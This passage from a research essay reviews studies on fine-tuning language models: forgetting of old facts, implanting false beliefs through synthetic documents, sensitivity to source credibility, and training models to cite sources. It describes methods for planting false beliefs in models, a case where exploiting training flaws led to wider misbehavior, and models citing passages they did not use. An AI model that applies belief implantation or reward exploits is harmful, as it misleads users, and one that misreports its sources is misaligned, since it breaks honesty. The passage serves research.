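Self-distillation cut the accuracy loss from about 15 points to about 2 and lowered accuracy on the new facts by only about one point. No method that directly limited weight changes, such as adapters or penalties on large changes, both learned the new facts and kept held-out accuracy above 84%. Updating only the attention layers protected the old facts because the model learned almost none of the new ones.

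The pattern held in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B, though the loss of accuracy was slightly smaller. Both scored about 85% on held-out facts after standard training and about 95% after self-distillation. The 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell more on "maybe known" facts, from about 64% to 43% with standard training and to 58% with self-distillation.

Kaplan and colleagues also fine-tuned the smaller model on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a dataset of ordinary instructions and responses. After standard training, accuracy on held-out facts was 7.4 points below the highest level any run reached, compared with 1.7 points after self-distillation. Standard training lowered accuracy by only 2.6 points from the model's own starting point. The test had just 229 questions, so the result is better evidence that the problem can arise with realistic data than of how large it is.

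### Three explanations for the lost facts

Kaplan and colleagues compare three explanations for why a model loses old facts. The first, which is close to Schulman's, is that the model becomes more inclined to answer without a basis because training rewards it for answering questions whose answers it doesn't have. The second is limited capacity, in which new facts push out old ones because the weights are nearly full. The third is interference, in which learning about one thing disturbs what the model has stored about similar things.

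To tell these apart, they trained the model to answer which real country an invented place was in, with the number of new facts ranging from a thousand to a million. Half of the experiments used names made from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena. The other half used random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". If copied behavior were the cause, both kinds of name should do similar harm, because both train the model to answer questions about unfamiliar places. If capacity were the cause, harm should depend on the number of facts. If interference were the cause, the names resembling real places should do more harm.

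The model learned all the new facts in every case. Learning a million facts about places with realistic invented names lowered accuracy on real places by 39 points, while learning a million about places named with random identifiers lowered it by no more than 4. Limited capacity is therefore a poor explanation for the larger loss, since the model had room for a million extra facts. Kaplan and colleagues also replaced one or two pieces of each invented name with random characters. With 10,000 new facts, accuracy fell by 10.3 points for the original invented names, 7.2 with one piece replaced, 3.8 with two replaced and 2.1 for identifiers. The kinds of name that caused larger losses also had internal representations closer to those of real cities before any fine-tuning.

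This is strong evidence that similarity matters, but it doesn't fully exclude copied behavior. A habit of guessing could also spread more readily to questions that look alike, and an identifier looks nothing like a city. Dang and colleagues' results suggest that the wording of the question also matters, since the harm in their reasoning tasks spread mainly to tasks with similar wording. Accuracy fell by 16.6% on tasks that shared most of their words with the training task but differed in meaning, and by 6.7% on tasks with the same meaning in different words. But shared wording can't be enough to cause harm, because Kaplan and colleagues' identifiers appeared in exactly the same question as the invented names and did very little harm.

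Kaplan and colleagues explain interference by treating the weights as an associative memory, which stores each subject's representation together with its answer. When training adds a new fact, it also shifts the scores of possible answers for every old subject:

shift in an answer's score = (push from the new answer) × (overlap between the new and old subjects)

Learning that Bergadena is in Greece thus pushes Milan toward Greece as well, because the model represents the two names similarly. The model loses the old fact if "Greece" overtakes "Italy" as the answer for Milan. With many new facts, the chance of this falls as the following ratio grows:

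*m* / ( η √(*S*/*d*) ), where *S* = *M* × (average squared overlap)

Here *m* is the old answer's lead over its closest alternative, η is the learning rate, *d* is the number of dimensions in a representation and *M* is the number of new facts. The formula gives a reason to expect the most damage to facts the model knows weakly, since *m* is small for them.

The formula fits the results less well if we use the similarity scores that Kaplan and colleagues measured as the overlaps. Random identifiers had an average similarity of 0.45 to real cities, so a million of them would give an *S* of at least 200,000. For 10,000 invented names, *S* can't exceed 10,000 even if the overlap is perfect. The formula therefore predicts more forgetting from the million identifiers, but they lowered performance by at most 4 points, while the 10,000 names lowered it by 10.3. Kaplan and colleagues describe the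 account as qualitative, and the similarity scores may be a poor measure of the overlap that matters. The experiments are stronger evidence for interference than for this formula.

### Guessing about what the model never learned

Kaplan and colleagues' held-out questions all concern facts the model could already give, so they don't test how it responds to questions about facts it never learned. Copied behavior is a more natural explanation for errors on unlearned facts, such as the confident predictions that Zucchet and colleagues' model made about people it hadn't been trained on. Researchers call errors on both known and unlearned facts hallucination, so some of the disagreement about causes may come from studying different errors.

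Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, provide evidence for copied behavior in ordinary, longer answers. They took 3,468 prompts with human-written responses and split each response into separate claims. To test whether the untrained model could recall each factual claim, they asked it five questions about the claim and sampled two answers to each. Another model then rewrote the responses without the claims the first model couldn't recall, or replaced a response with a refusal if too little was left. About 79% of the factual claims remained.

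Becker and colleagues trained one copy of Qwen3 4B on the original responses and another on the rewritten ones, then asked both for biographies of 500 people. Evidence supported 36.0% of the first copy's claims and 56.2% of the second's. By those percentages, unsupported claims fell from about 9,000 to 2,000. But supported claims also fell, from 5,061 to 2,561, and refusals rose from 4 to 252. Almost all the refusals were about people whom the first copy had described falsely. The second copy became more accurate largely by making fewer claims, as we would expect if training affects how readily a model answers. A milder filter, which removed claims to which the model assigned low probability, kept 5,043 supported claims and cut the unsupported ones to about 6,100.

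A developer who wants to add new facts can't use this approach on those facts, since it removes what the model doesn't yet know. It could still be useful for the rest of the training data, so that the model doesn't learn to guess from examples meant only to teach it how to respond.

### Costs beyond lost facts

Learning new facts can also damage a model's skills. *MixSD* (2026) trained Qwen3 models of three sizes on a small set of facts about invented people, places and organizations. With standard fine-tuning, all three recalled at least 99% of the facts. But average scores on five tests of mathematics, coding and general knowledge fell from 72.2% to 46.1% for the 8-billion-parameter model and from 82.6% to 43.2% for the 4-billion-parameter model.

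Some of the models also became worse at reading, which is more worrying for anyone who hopes to check a learned claim. The researchers put the relevant facts in the input, among about fifty others, and asked the same kind of question. The smallest model answered all of these correctly before training but only 9% afterward. The largest fell from 98% to 77%, although the middle one improved from 84% to 96%. Giving the source to a model that had become worse at reading therefore wouldn't reliably correct it. Training on bare answers may have made these models less likely to work through a text.

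As a remedy, *MixSD* builds the training answers from the model's own words. It takes each word from one of two copies of the model, chosen at random, only one of which can see the new fact. With an even mix, the largest model recalled 97% of the new facts, scored 72.4% on the general tests, and got 98% right when the facts were in its input. The middle-sized model kept most of its general ability but recalled only 89% of the new facts.

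"Self-distillation" covers several methods, and not all work as well as Kaplan and colleagues' version. In one that *MixSD* used for comparison, the model being trained writes its own answers, and a copy of it that can see the fact grades each word. This left the smallest model with an average of 5.1% on the general tests, compared with 14.3% after standard fine-tuning. *Disentangling Self-Distillation* (2026) compared many variants in more than 1,200 runs on two models and five tasks. Standard fine-tuning still learned the new task best in most cases, but most self-distillation settings kept more of the model's general ability for the amount they learned. Developers therefore usually have to give up some new learning or some general ability, although the loss in Kaplan and colleagues' experiment was small.

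### What the damage means for a newly learned claim

None of this shows that a newly learned claim lacks warrant. In Kaplan and colleagues' main experiment, standard training left the model correct on 94.6% of the new facts, and the facts it lost were old ones. If the March bulletin's "40 units" had been among the new facts, the model would probably have reproduced it and instead got wrong some other figure that it used to get right. "Fine-tuning on new knowledge encourages hallucination" is easy to misread as meaning that models get the new knowledge wrong.

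A model can also get the new material wrong. Porwal, S and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Hallucinations in Domain-Adapted Large Language Models*, ran a small test on the old model Llama 2. They had GPT-4 grade its answers about a software library it had trained on, and GPT-4 marked 18% of them wrong. But these errors are failures to learn the material, and detecting them requires a different test from the one that detects damage to the model's knowledge of other facts.

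A reliabilist could argue that the damage has no bearing on the new claim, just as a misprint on one page of an encyclopedia doesn't weaken the support for an entry on another. They could describe the process as "answering questions about the latest training facts", which is right about 95% of the time, and conclude that the answer is warranted whatever has happened to the rest of the model.

The user, however, can't tell a damaged answer from a sound one. Suppose half of a user's questions concern newly trained facts and half concern facts the model already had, and the user doesn't know which are which. Using Kaplan and colleagues' figures, the user can expect about 86% of the answers to be right after standard training, the average of 94.6% and 78.0%, and about 92% after self-distillation. "40 units" belongs to the more reliable group, but after standard training a user who doesn't know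 this has reason to be only 86% confident in it. The damage therefore lowers the user's warrant for the claim, even though the claim is no less likely to be right.

A user who learns that the developer fine-tuned the model without protecting old facts also gains an undercutting defeater for any answer whose group is unclear. A reader who heard that a fifth of an encyclopedia's entries were corrupted would likewise hesitate to trust any of them. The developer could remove much of this doubt by publishing a list of the training documents and separate accuracy figures for new and old facts.

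The percentages don't transfer to the large commercial models that most people use. They come from tests on questions with one short correct answer, mostly in models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, although Dang and colleagues confirmed their main findings in one with 32 billion. Developers also often train on whole passages instead of question-and-answer pairs. Developers who put the new facts in an adapter can detach it to get the original model's answers back, but the model may still get old facts wrong while the adapter is attached.

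The same damage can affect the new claim when the developer trains the model again. If a second batch of bulletins follows in the autumn, "40 units" will be one of the old facts. If interference is the main cause of forgetting, the model will be especially likely to forget this figure, because the new bulletins will probably concern contaminants with similar names. The risk is higher still if the model gives the figure only for some wordings of the question, as with the maybe-known facts, on which accuracy fell from 64% to 43%. After each further round of training, someone therefore has to test the old claims again, including those that the new documents never mention.

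## Whether training takes account of a source's credibility

A careful reader trusts a health agency's figure more than a blogger's guess. If training also gave more weight to credible sources, it would favor checked claims without relying on the developer to select the documents. Researchers have often used false claims to study whether it does, because a model that comes to accept one almost certainly learned it from the training documents.

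### Implanting a false claim

Synthetic document fine-tuning trains a model on many generated documents that all treat a chosen claim as true. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) used it to implant 24 false claims, one at a time, in the open-weight model Llama 3.3 70B. For each claim, they began with a multi-paragraph description of a world in which it was true, such as one where bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. A language model then planned, wrote and revised documents set in that world, including news articles and textbook passages. The researchers trained Llama on 40,000 of these documents, each about 500 tokens long, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. The web pages helped keep the model from bringing up the claim in unrelated conversations.

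The claims varied in plausibility. Some concerned events after Llama's training data ended, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group of countries. Others contradicted earlier news, or were technical falsehoods that sound right, such as Roman concrete repairing itself by absorbing methane. The least plausible, such as gravity following an inverse cube law instead of an inverse square law, contradicted basic knowledge.

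A model that repeats a claim when asked may only have memorized an answer. Slocum and colleagues therefore measured "belief depth", which is how far an implanted claim behaves like something the model learned in its original training. They looked for three signs of it:

- Generality: the model uses the claim in tasks that don't mention it. For the cake claim, they asked the model to write code for a smart oven and to estimate bakeries' maintenance budgets, which depend on how hot the ovens run.
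- Robustness: the model keeps to the claim under challenge, for example during a four-turn debate with another model that points out contradictions.
- Internal representations: the model's internal activity looks the way it does for true statements. To check this, they trained probes, which are simple classifiers that try to tell true statements from false ones by that activity.

On most claims, the trained models showed all three signs. In one robustness test, the researchers told a model that it had just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer from common sense. This warning lowered belief only slightly, but it lowered belief much more when the same model had only read the claim in its prompt. Reasoning for up to 1,200 tokens also had almost no effect in a Qwen model trained the same way, and the model rarely changed its position partway through.

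The method often failed on claims that contradict basic knowledge. The model trained on the gravity claim used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems, but recognized the law as false when asked to find the errors in a passage about it. The researchers also trained a stricter probe on implanted claims in a smaller Llama model, and it too distinguished most implanted falsehoods from true statements. It missed all the claims about events after the training cutoff and three of the five about earlier events. Slocum and colleagues caution that a probe may detect quirks of generated text, so its success doesn't prove that the model disbelieves a claim.

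What a model already knows therefore affects how deeply it absorbs a new claim in training. The probability that the original model assigned to the false answer on multiple-choice questions predicted this depth fairly well, with an R² near 0.6 on most tests. But this gives little protection against a wrong contaminant limit, since a model that has never seen the limit has no basis for assigning 60 units a lower probability than 40.

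These models also defended false claims against good objections, often by citing details from the invented documents, so a model's firmness isn't evidence that its claim is warranted. A user who asks a chatbot "are you sure?" and gets a confident defense of "40 units" has learned very little about where the figure came from.

### Changing the apparent source

To test the effect of credibility, Slocum and colleagues had the model Claude change how the finished documents identified their sources, and as little else as possible. One version attributed the claims to famous people and institutions, another to believable invented ones, and a third removed all affiliations. Models trained on these versions accepted the claims to about the same degree.

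Replacing technical language with lay language lowered belief somewhat on some tests. This could mean that training responds to an expert tone, but the rewriting also made many documents more generic. The drop was clearest on a test where the model had to choose between two highly technical accounts, so the model may have just lacked the vocabulary.

Consistency and directness mattered more. In another experiment, the researchers started with documents that were vague, contradicted the description of the invented world and contained unfilled placeholders for names. Revising them to agree with the description, or to state the claim more directly, increased belief substantially. Making them more realistic had much less effect.

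The credibility test could have missed a small effect. Models typically came to believe a claim after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents, so the 40,000 used in this test may have been enough to implant a claim regardless of who seemed to be making it. The drop with lay language shows that some of the tests could still detect a difference with that many documents, but a test with fewer would be more sensitive. The documents in each version also agreed with one another, so no model had to learn from conflicting sources, such as an agency and a blogger who gave different figures.

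Slocum and colleagues put a notice at the top of each document saying it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. In another version, they also listed which parts were false. The models' belief fell only for claims that contradicted basic knowledge, although the models easily recognized the documents as false when asked about them. The warning seems to have had little effect from the start, whereas in the cases of forgotten defeat, a person who reads "I'm only guessing" may take it into account and later forget it.

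One kind of warning did work, an instruction to pretend that the claim was true. When the researchers trained a model on conversations with this instruction and then removed the instruction, the model no longer accepted the claim. They suggest that training had changed how the model plays a role without changing its ordinary answers.

*Negation Neglect* (Mayne, McKinney and colleagues, 2026) also found that models came to accept claims from documents that flagged them as false. An Ars Technica article about the work, *LLMs believe false statements even after explicit warnings that they're false*, reports that this happened even when the documents attributed the claim to an unreliable source, such as a debunked conspiracy website. Specific corrections, such as naming the real winner of a race, lowered the average rate of belief across six claims to 39.9%.

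Some attributions may matter more than others. In an informal experiment posted on LessWrong, the user gabeorosan found that a plain denial had little effect on models' belief in a text. Attributing the text to a known fiction author, or adding a credible expert's denial, lowered belief significantly more. This is weak evidence, but it suggests that forms of doubt common in ordinary text may have more effect in training.

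### Teaching a model which source to trust

An older experiment found that training can take account of a source's record. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (2024, first posted in 2023), Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues used Pythia, a model with 2.8 billion parameters, and facts about 4,000 famous people. They replaced each name with a random alias. A "definition" then linked an alias to a name, for example "xyz" to Cleopatra, and began with one of two tags. The tags were random strings, so they meant nothing to the model beforehand.

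The training had two stages:

1. The model learned from definitions and from questions and answers about the same aliases. Definitions with the reliable tag always matched the answers, so if "xyz" was Cleopatra, the answer to "What did xyz do?" was "Queen". Definitions with the unreliable tag never matched. If "abc" was supposedly Socrates, the answers described someone else.
2. The model learned new definitions, some with each tag, and no questions or answers. The researchers then asked it about the new aliases.

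The model correctly answered more questions about aliases whose definitions carried the reliable tag. The difference was small but clear over 20 runs. In the second stage, both sets of definitions were accurate and the model predicted their text equally well, so the difference must have come from what it had learned about the tags in the first stage. Krasheninnikov and colleagues call the effect implicit meta-learning, because ordinary training changed how the model learned from later text without being designed to.

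The effect depended on how well the tags predicted accuracy, and it disappeared when each tag was right half the time. When the reliable tag was right 95% of the time, the model relied more on false definitions with that tag than on true ones with the unreliable tag. Someone could exploit this by forging a bulletin with the agency's mark.

The researchers found a possible mechanism in the gradients, the directions in which training would adjust the weights for particular examples. After the model had learned from the first set, its gradients for new, reliably tagged definitions aligned more closely with its gradients for the matching questions. Learning such a definition would therefore also tend to improve the model's answers to those questions. It is still unclear why the gradients align this way.

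When Krasheninnikov and colleagues asked the model directly for the name behind an alias, it did best on definitions with a third tag that it had never seen before. The model may have learned to discount the unreliable tag more than to trust the reliable one, but the researchers couldn't explain the result. When they trained the model on all the data at once, it did better with the reliable tag than with the new one.

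They also used a probe to try to recover an alias's tag from the model's internal activity while it answered questions. With their usual word order, the probe did no better than guessing. So the tag can affect what a model learns without leaving a record that a simple probe can find. If the same happened with the March bulletin, the agency's standing could help explain why the model answers "40 units" even if the model couldn't name the agency.

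### Why both results can hold

In Krasheninnikov and colleagues' first stage, definitions with one tag helped the model predict the answers and definitions with the other didn't, so distinguishing between sources improved its predictions. Slocum and colleagues' documents included nothing comparable, so their model could favor famous institutions only if its original training had already taught it to learn more from them. Ordinary text probably teaches this weakly, because famous universities are named in jokes, hoaxes and misquotations as well as in careful reports. Even in the toy experiment, a tag that was only loosely related to accuracy had little effect.

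The amount of repetition also differs. In the tag experiment, each alias had a single short definition, whereas Slocum and colleagues' model was trained on tens of thousands of documents containing the same claim. That much repetition could easily hide a small effect of the source.

A developer might therefore be able to make training favor official documents by marking them consistently and adding questions whose answers agree with them. But nobody has shown that this works with ordinary documents, and Krasheninnikov and colleagues list their reliance on toy data as a limitation.

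### Sources in the model's input

Models do respond to a source's identity when they read. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open-weight models two tables that disagreed about a fictional person, place or event. They compared each model's choice with and without the names of invented sources:

preference for source A = *P*(A's answer | tables with sources) − *P*(A's answer | tables alone)

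Subtracting the second probability removes any preference the model already had for one of the answers. Eleven of the 13 models preferred government agencies and newspapers to social media users and named individuals. All 13 preferred sources with larger audiences.

Repetition reversed these preferences. When a table from one social media user appeared twice and the government's table once, all the models favored the social media user's answer. Identical tables from two different users had a similar effect. But when a single table carried both users' names, the models kept favoring the government's answer. These models responded more to repeated text than to the number of people who agreed, much as Slocum and colleagues' models responded more to repetition than to a source's standing.

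Asking models to consider credibility and disregard repetition helped, but usually not enough. Schuster and colleagues had more success when they further trained a small Gemma model to give the same answer whether or not a table was repeated, and also prompted it to consider credibility. In a comparison between government sources and unattributed text, this cut the effect of repetition by 79.2% and kept 72.5% of the original preference for government sources.

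Models also follow hints that should count for nothing. Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, added suggested answers to four-choice questions and attributed them to a professor, a friend or a dog. The professor had the most influence, but the dog had about as much as the friend. In another test, the prompt stated how often the source was right. If a source is right with probability *r* and otherwise picks one of the three wrong answers at random, a hint should change the logarithm of the odds of the suggested answer by

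log( 3*r* / (1 − *r*) )

At *r* = 25%, which is chance, this is zero. Below that it is negative, so a hint from a source that is always wrong should rule the answer out. Yet two small models, with between 2 and 4 billion parameters, moved toward the suggestion even when the prompt put the source's accuracy at zero. Raising the stated accuracy from 5% to 95% should have multiplied the odds by about 360, but on average it multiplied them by about 4 in the Qwen model and 1.5 in the Gemma model. Both also moved slightly toward suggestions from a "malicious actor".

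Models vary widely in how much a source's stated reliability affects whether they follow it. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) tested responses to wrong suggestions from a source that the prompt described as 20%, 50% or 90% reliable. As the stated reliability rose from 20% to 90%, the rate of following the suggestions rose from 1.3% to 58.6% for a Gemma model and from 2.6% to 20.3% for a Claude model. The rate barely changed for a GPT model and a Qwen model.

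A model may misjudge a source, or it may judge the source correctly and fail to act on that judgment. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) credits an earlier benchmark, Learn2Discern, with separating these failures. *The SMeL Test* (Ahdritz and Kleiman, 2025) found many cases of the second failure. All the models it tested could identify the better sources. But when the only relevant document was fan fiction, OpenAI's o3 repeated its claim 99.8% of the time, despite instructions to ignore untrustworthy sources and admit when it didn't know. When an encyclopedia article contradicted the fan fiction, o3 gave a wrong answer only 2.8% of the time. Newer models may do better at both tasks.

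Ahdritz and Kleiman also tested Llama 3.3 70B, the model in Slocum and colleagues' main experiments. When an encyclopedia article and a post from the anonymous forum 4chan disagreed, Llama failed to give the encyclopedia's answer 18.3% of the time. A model that ignored the source would have failed about half the time, so Llama was clearly using some sign of quality, possibly the writing style as well as the web address. Slocum and colleagues likewise found that contradictory evidence changed their trained models' answers more when it looked more authoritative, and most when it appeared to come from a web search. A user can therefore often correct a wrong figure that a model has learned by supplying a good source, but a bad source could mislead the model in the same way.

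Models thus give a source's credibility some weight when they read, although repetition can outweigh it. They seem to give it much less weight during training, unless something in the training data rewards them for telling sources apart. The difference is similar for denials. Guo and colleagues' models moved away from an answer when a professor said it was wrong, whereas Mayne and colleagues' models learned claims from documents that denied them.

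### From invented claims to ordinary documents

Training on invented claims shows that a model can learn to use and defend a claim that has no evidence behind it. It also shows that attaching a respected institution's name to a claim doesn't by itself make the model absorb it more deeply.

These results are less informative about a single bulletin from a real agency. Few real claims appear in 40,000 documents that all agree. A bulletin also differs from a blog post in its format, its style and the other pages that quote it. Slocum and colleagues deliberately left most of these differences out of their rewriting, but training might respond to them even if it ignores the source's name.

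Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, found that training a model on one implanted claim also weakened its general ability to tell real things from invented ones. Some of the model's apparent belief in the claim could come from this loss, which a single bulletin would be much less likely to cause.

It is also hard to be sure that these models believe anything. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) warns that an implanted belief may be a role the model plays, or may appear only in some contexts. Slocum and colleagues have some evidence against role-play. When a false answer would have caused harm, a model they had told to pretend mostly dropped the claim, while the trained models kept to the more plausible claims. But an implanted belief doesn't always have the effects its developers want. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026)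 used much the same method to teach Llama that exploiting flaws in its training tasks is compatible with good behavior, but such exploits still led to wider misbehavior.

For a user of the model trained on the March bulletin, whether the agency's standing affected the answer matters more than whether the model believes the figure. If the developer trained it on a mixture of official and unofficial pages, these experiments give little reason to assume that training distinguished between them. To find out, a researcher could train a model on equal numbers of real agency and blog pages that disagree, then swap the names on the pages and train a second copy. If both copies gave the same figures, the names would have made no difference.

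## Training models to name their sources from memory

If a model that answers "40 units" could also name the March bulletin, a user would know where to check. Ordinary training doesn't reliably teach this. The model is trained to predict the next word, so it learns to give a title after a fact only if the training text puts them in that order. A bulletin's title usually appears once, at the top, before the figures, so training on it doesn't reward the model for recalling the title from a figure. Pages collected from the web often have no usable title.

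Models do learn some of these links, mostly for well-known works that many authors cite. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Citing Less Critically*, removed the citation sentences from 1,746 papers on language processing and asked six models to fill the gaps with real papers. A bibliographic database had records for 86.7% of the human authors' references, compared with 39.5% (Claude 3.5 Haiku) to 81.9% (DeepSeek-V3.2) of the models' references. A match shows only that a paper exists, not that it supports the sentence. The papers the models chose also had 1.3 to 4.5 times as many citations as the ones the human authors chose. This fits Reynolds's prediction that training preserves particulars less consistently than general patterns, and a single agency bulletin is a very obscure source.

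### Identifiers in the training text

Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024), in *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, tried to train a model to link its answers to the documents that support them. The model first trains on documents that each contain a unique identifier, then on questions whose answers end with the identifier of the supporting document. The researchers wrote these questions for only half of the documents and tested the model on the other half, to see whether it could cite documents it had not been trained to cite.

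The experiment used 100,000 short documents about invented people and a model with 1.1 billion parameters. Each document mixed facts about two to four people, and each fact appeared in only one document. Each document's identifier combined the first three letters of each person's surname, as in "bro-goo-aus-joh".

When the identifier appeared once, at the start or end of a document, the model cited the test documents poorly. An identifier at the end teaches the model to produce it after reading the whole document, but a question supplies only one fact. Repeating the identifier after every sentence worked much better, though it made the training text about 80% longer. The model then answered 88.8% of the test questions correctly, and its first choice of identifier was right for 47.3% of those correct answers. To avoid the repetition, another version kept one identifier at the end and taught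 the model to write out the rest of the document between its answer and the identifier.

The model also had to be trained on each document in several forms. Khalifa and colleagues added copies of each document with the sentences shuffled, and citations improved. When they instead copied individual facts into other documents, the answers improved but the citations didn't. A likely explanation is that a model can learn an identifier as the next item in a fixed string of sentences. Shuffling breaks up the string, so the model has to use the facts to predict the identifier. Copying a fact into other documents trains the model more on that fact but ties it to several identifiers.

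The model doesn't seem to have simply guessed the identifiers from surnames in the questions, even though the identifiers contained parts of surnames. When two questions concerned different people with the same surname, the model's ten most likely identifiers for each question barely overlapped. Random eight-digit identifiers also worked, with 39.8% correct.

All of these documents used stock sentences such as "Lora Johnston works at Microsoft Teams", and the questions closely followed their wording. Real documents are longer, and people ask about them in words the author never used.

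### Training in both directions

In *CitePretrain*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025) used a more realistic corpus of about 392 million tokens, drawn from Wikipedia articles, web pages, scientific papers and RepliQA, a set of invented documents. Titles served as identifiers, and the software prevented the model from citing any title outside the corpus.

Their baseline, passive indexing, adds the title to the end of each stretch of text. Active indexing also trains the model on questions and answers that another language model writes, in two directions:

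- Source to fact: the question names a document and asks about something in it. For the water bulletin, it might be "What limit does the agency's March 2025 bulletin set?", with the answer "provisionally 40 units".
- Fact to source: the writing model receives related passages from several documents. It writes a task that draws on all of them, such as comparing the limits for several contaminants, and an answer that gives a title after each claim.

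This extra text was seven times as long as the original documents. In a final stage, the model learned from examples to answer questions with citations.

Huang and colleagues scored the citations in two ways:

precision = citations that support their claim / all citations

recall = claims that their citations fully support / all claims

Suppose an answer makes four claims about the contaminant. The first cites the March bulletin, which supports it. The second cites the same bulletin, which also supports it, and an unrelated report. The other two have no citations. Two of the three citations support their claims, so precision is 67%. Two of the four claims have full support, so recall is 50%. For short questions with one known source, the researchers counted a citation as correct only if it named that source.

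The table gives precision and recall, in percent, for the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5.

| Source of the questions | No training on the documents | Passive indexing | Active indexing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 20.0 / 21.2 | 24.1 / 24.2 | 30.9 / 31.1 |
| Web pages | 5.9 / 6.4 | 8.9 / 9.0 | 29.3 / 29.5 |
| Scientific papers | 0.6 / 0.8 | 2.4 / 2.4 | 32.6 / 33.6 |
| Invented documents | 0.9 / 1.3 | 2.4 / 2.5 | 24.4 / 25.7 |

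Passive indexing did poorly outside Wikipedia, where a title is often the name of the thing being described. Active indexing did far better, but around seven in ten citations were still wrong. Precision was higher with a larger model, ranging from 10.5% to 23.9% for a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and from 30.8% to 40.9% for one with 14 billion. On the invented documents, fact-to-source training alone gave the 7-billion-parameter model a precision of 21.6%, compared with 12.6% for source-to-fact training. We would expect this, since the test also requires going from a fact to a title.

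More repetition can't replace this variety. Extra passes over the same invented documents raised a passively indexed model's accuracy at naming a document from its full text from 27.0% to 74.6%. But when the model had only a question and its own answer, its accuracy fell from 7.8% to 6.0%. Active indexing reached 95.2% and 54.2% on the same two tests. Rewording the facts without practice in citing them also worked less well than active indexing.

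Active indexing seems to add little to the usual damage from training on new documents. After training on the invented documents alone, the model's accuracy on a general trivia test fell from 56.0% to 50.5% with active indexing, and to 50.8% when the documents had no titles.

### Whether the cited document produced the answer

Huang and colleagues hold that when a model trained this way reproduces a title, the title is evidence both of where the fact came from and of what supports it. They tested whether the model was instead picking titles that sound right. For each question about the invented documents, they ranked all 6,822 titles by how close they were in meaning to the question and its answer. The right title ranked 208th on average. Citations were correct 55.9% of the time when the right title was among the closest, and 40.0% of the time when it was hardest to guess. The model had therefore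 learned real links between facts and titles.

This doesn't show that the answer came from the cited document. The model writes its answer before the title, and nothing in the training requires both to draw on the same document. In one of Huang and colleagues' examples, the model correctly dated the last game of Copenhagen's basketball season but cited the Wikipedia article on Copenhagen, which doesn't mention it. In 6.2% of the cases they checked, the model named the right document but gave a wrong answer.

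A version of the model that had never trained on the invented documents still gave answers that the grader accepted for 24.2% of the questions, compared with 31.9% after active indexing. Many of the accepted answers may therefore have been good guesses, so it can be hard to tell where an answer came from even though no other text contains the documents' facts. If the model guesses an answer and then gives the correct title, it names a document that supports the answer but didn't produce it.

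Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, measured this gap in models that had the sources in front of them. They follow earlier work in calling a citation correct if the passage supports the claim, and faithful if the passage also influenced it. They tested faithfulness by changing the passages:

1. A model reads five retrieved passages and answers a question with citations.
2. The researchers find a number or date that appears in both the answer and the passages. They replace it with a false one everywhere in the passages, including the titles.
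3. The model answers the same question again from the altered passages.

If the model now gives the false value, it relied on the passages, and if it repeats the original value, it answered from memory. The researchers left out cases where the model gave neither value or where the question itself contained the value. When they changed the founding date of the Seljuk Empire to 1866, for example, a Qwen model still wrote the true date, 1037, and cited two passages for it. When they changed the date of the first iPhone to 1967, the same model accepted the change, so its citation was faithful even though the answer was absurd.

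Six models made between 1.2% and 15.7% of their claims from memory. The four models above 1.5 billion parameters attached citations to 89% to 100% of these claims, about as often as to claims from the passages. None of those citations could support its claim, because the researchers had removed the value from every passage. A citation from these models is therefore almost no evidence of whether the model used the passage.

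The percentage of claims that models made from memory depends on how far the researchers moved the dates. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, it was 4.6% when they moved a date by two to five years and 16.3% when they moved it by more than a century. Ignoring a wildly wrong date is good judgment, so the lower figure is the better estimate of ordinary unfaithful citation. An early version of the test left the titles unchanged, so models could read the true value there, which roughly doubled the apparent rate.

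Automatic checks of whether a passage supports a claim didn't detect which claims came from memory. Abbas and colleagues measured how often a check rated a random claim from memory as more suspicious than a random claim from the passages, where guessing would score 0.5. Their main checker scored between 0.45 and 0.55. They explain that a model answering from memory picks a passage that agrees with its answer, so the check finds no mismatch. That explains ordinary retrieval well but not this result, because the altered passages contradicted the remembered values. The checkers evidently also miss a mismatched number when the passage is on the right subject.

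Comparing the probability of the disputed value with and without the passages worked better, with an average score of 0.79. But this comparison mostly measures what the model already knew. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model could give 220 of the values without any passages, yet it followed the altered passages in 191 of those cases. Models were more likely to answer from memory when they already knew a fact, but that knowledge alone isn't enough to tell whether they did.

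### A sign of earlier exposure

Altering a passage makes it conflict with the model's memory. In ordinary use the two often match, and then the answer looks the same whichever one the model relied on. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The Attribution Blind Spot*, looked for a difference in the model's internal activity. They ran nine models with and without a passage and recorded how this activity changed at several layers. They then used a simple classifier to predict from these changes whether the passage had probably been in the model's training data.

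On Wikipedia passages, the classifier scored between 0.71 and 0.95 on the same scale, while methods based on the probability the model assigned to the text scored between 0.55 and 0.60. So the activity differs, on average, between passages the model was probably trained on and passages it wasn't.

The signal can't establish the source of a single answer. A model can answer from the passage in front of it even if the passage is familiar from training, and an unfamiliar passage can prompt it to recall something similar that it learned in training. Yu and colleagues say they measure exposure, which only makes an answer from memory possible.

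Even the evidence of exposure is open to question. The familiar passages all dated from before March 2017 and the unfamiliar ones from after February 2018, so the classifier might partly be detecting the age of the text. Yu and colleagues matched some passages by topic, but these still differed in date. On another set of Wikipedia passages, the classifier did no better than guessing, which Yu and colleagues attribute to how that set was assembled.

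### Tracing an answer from outside the model

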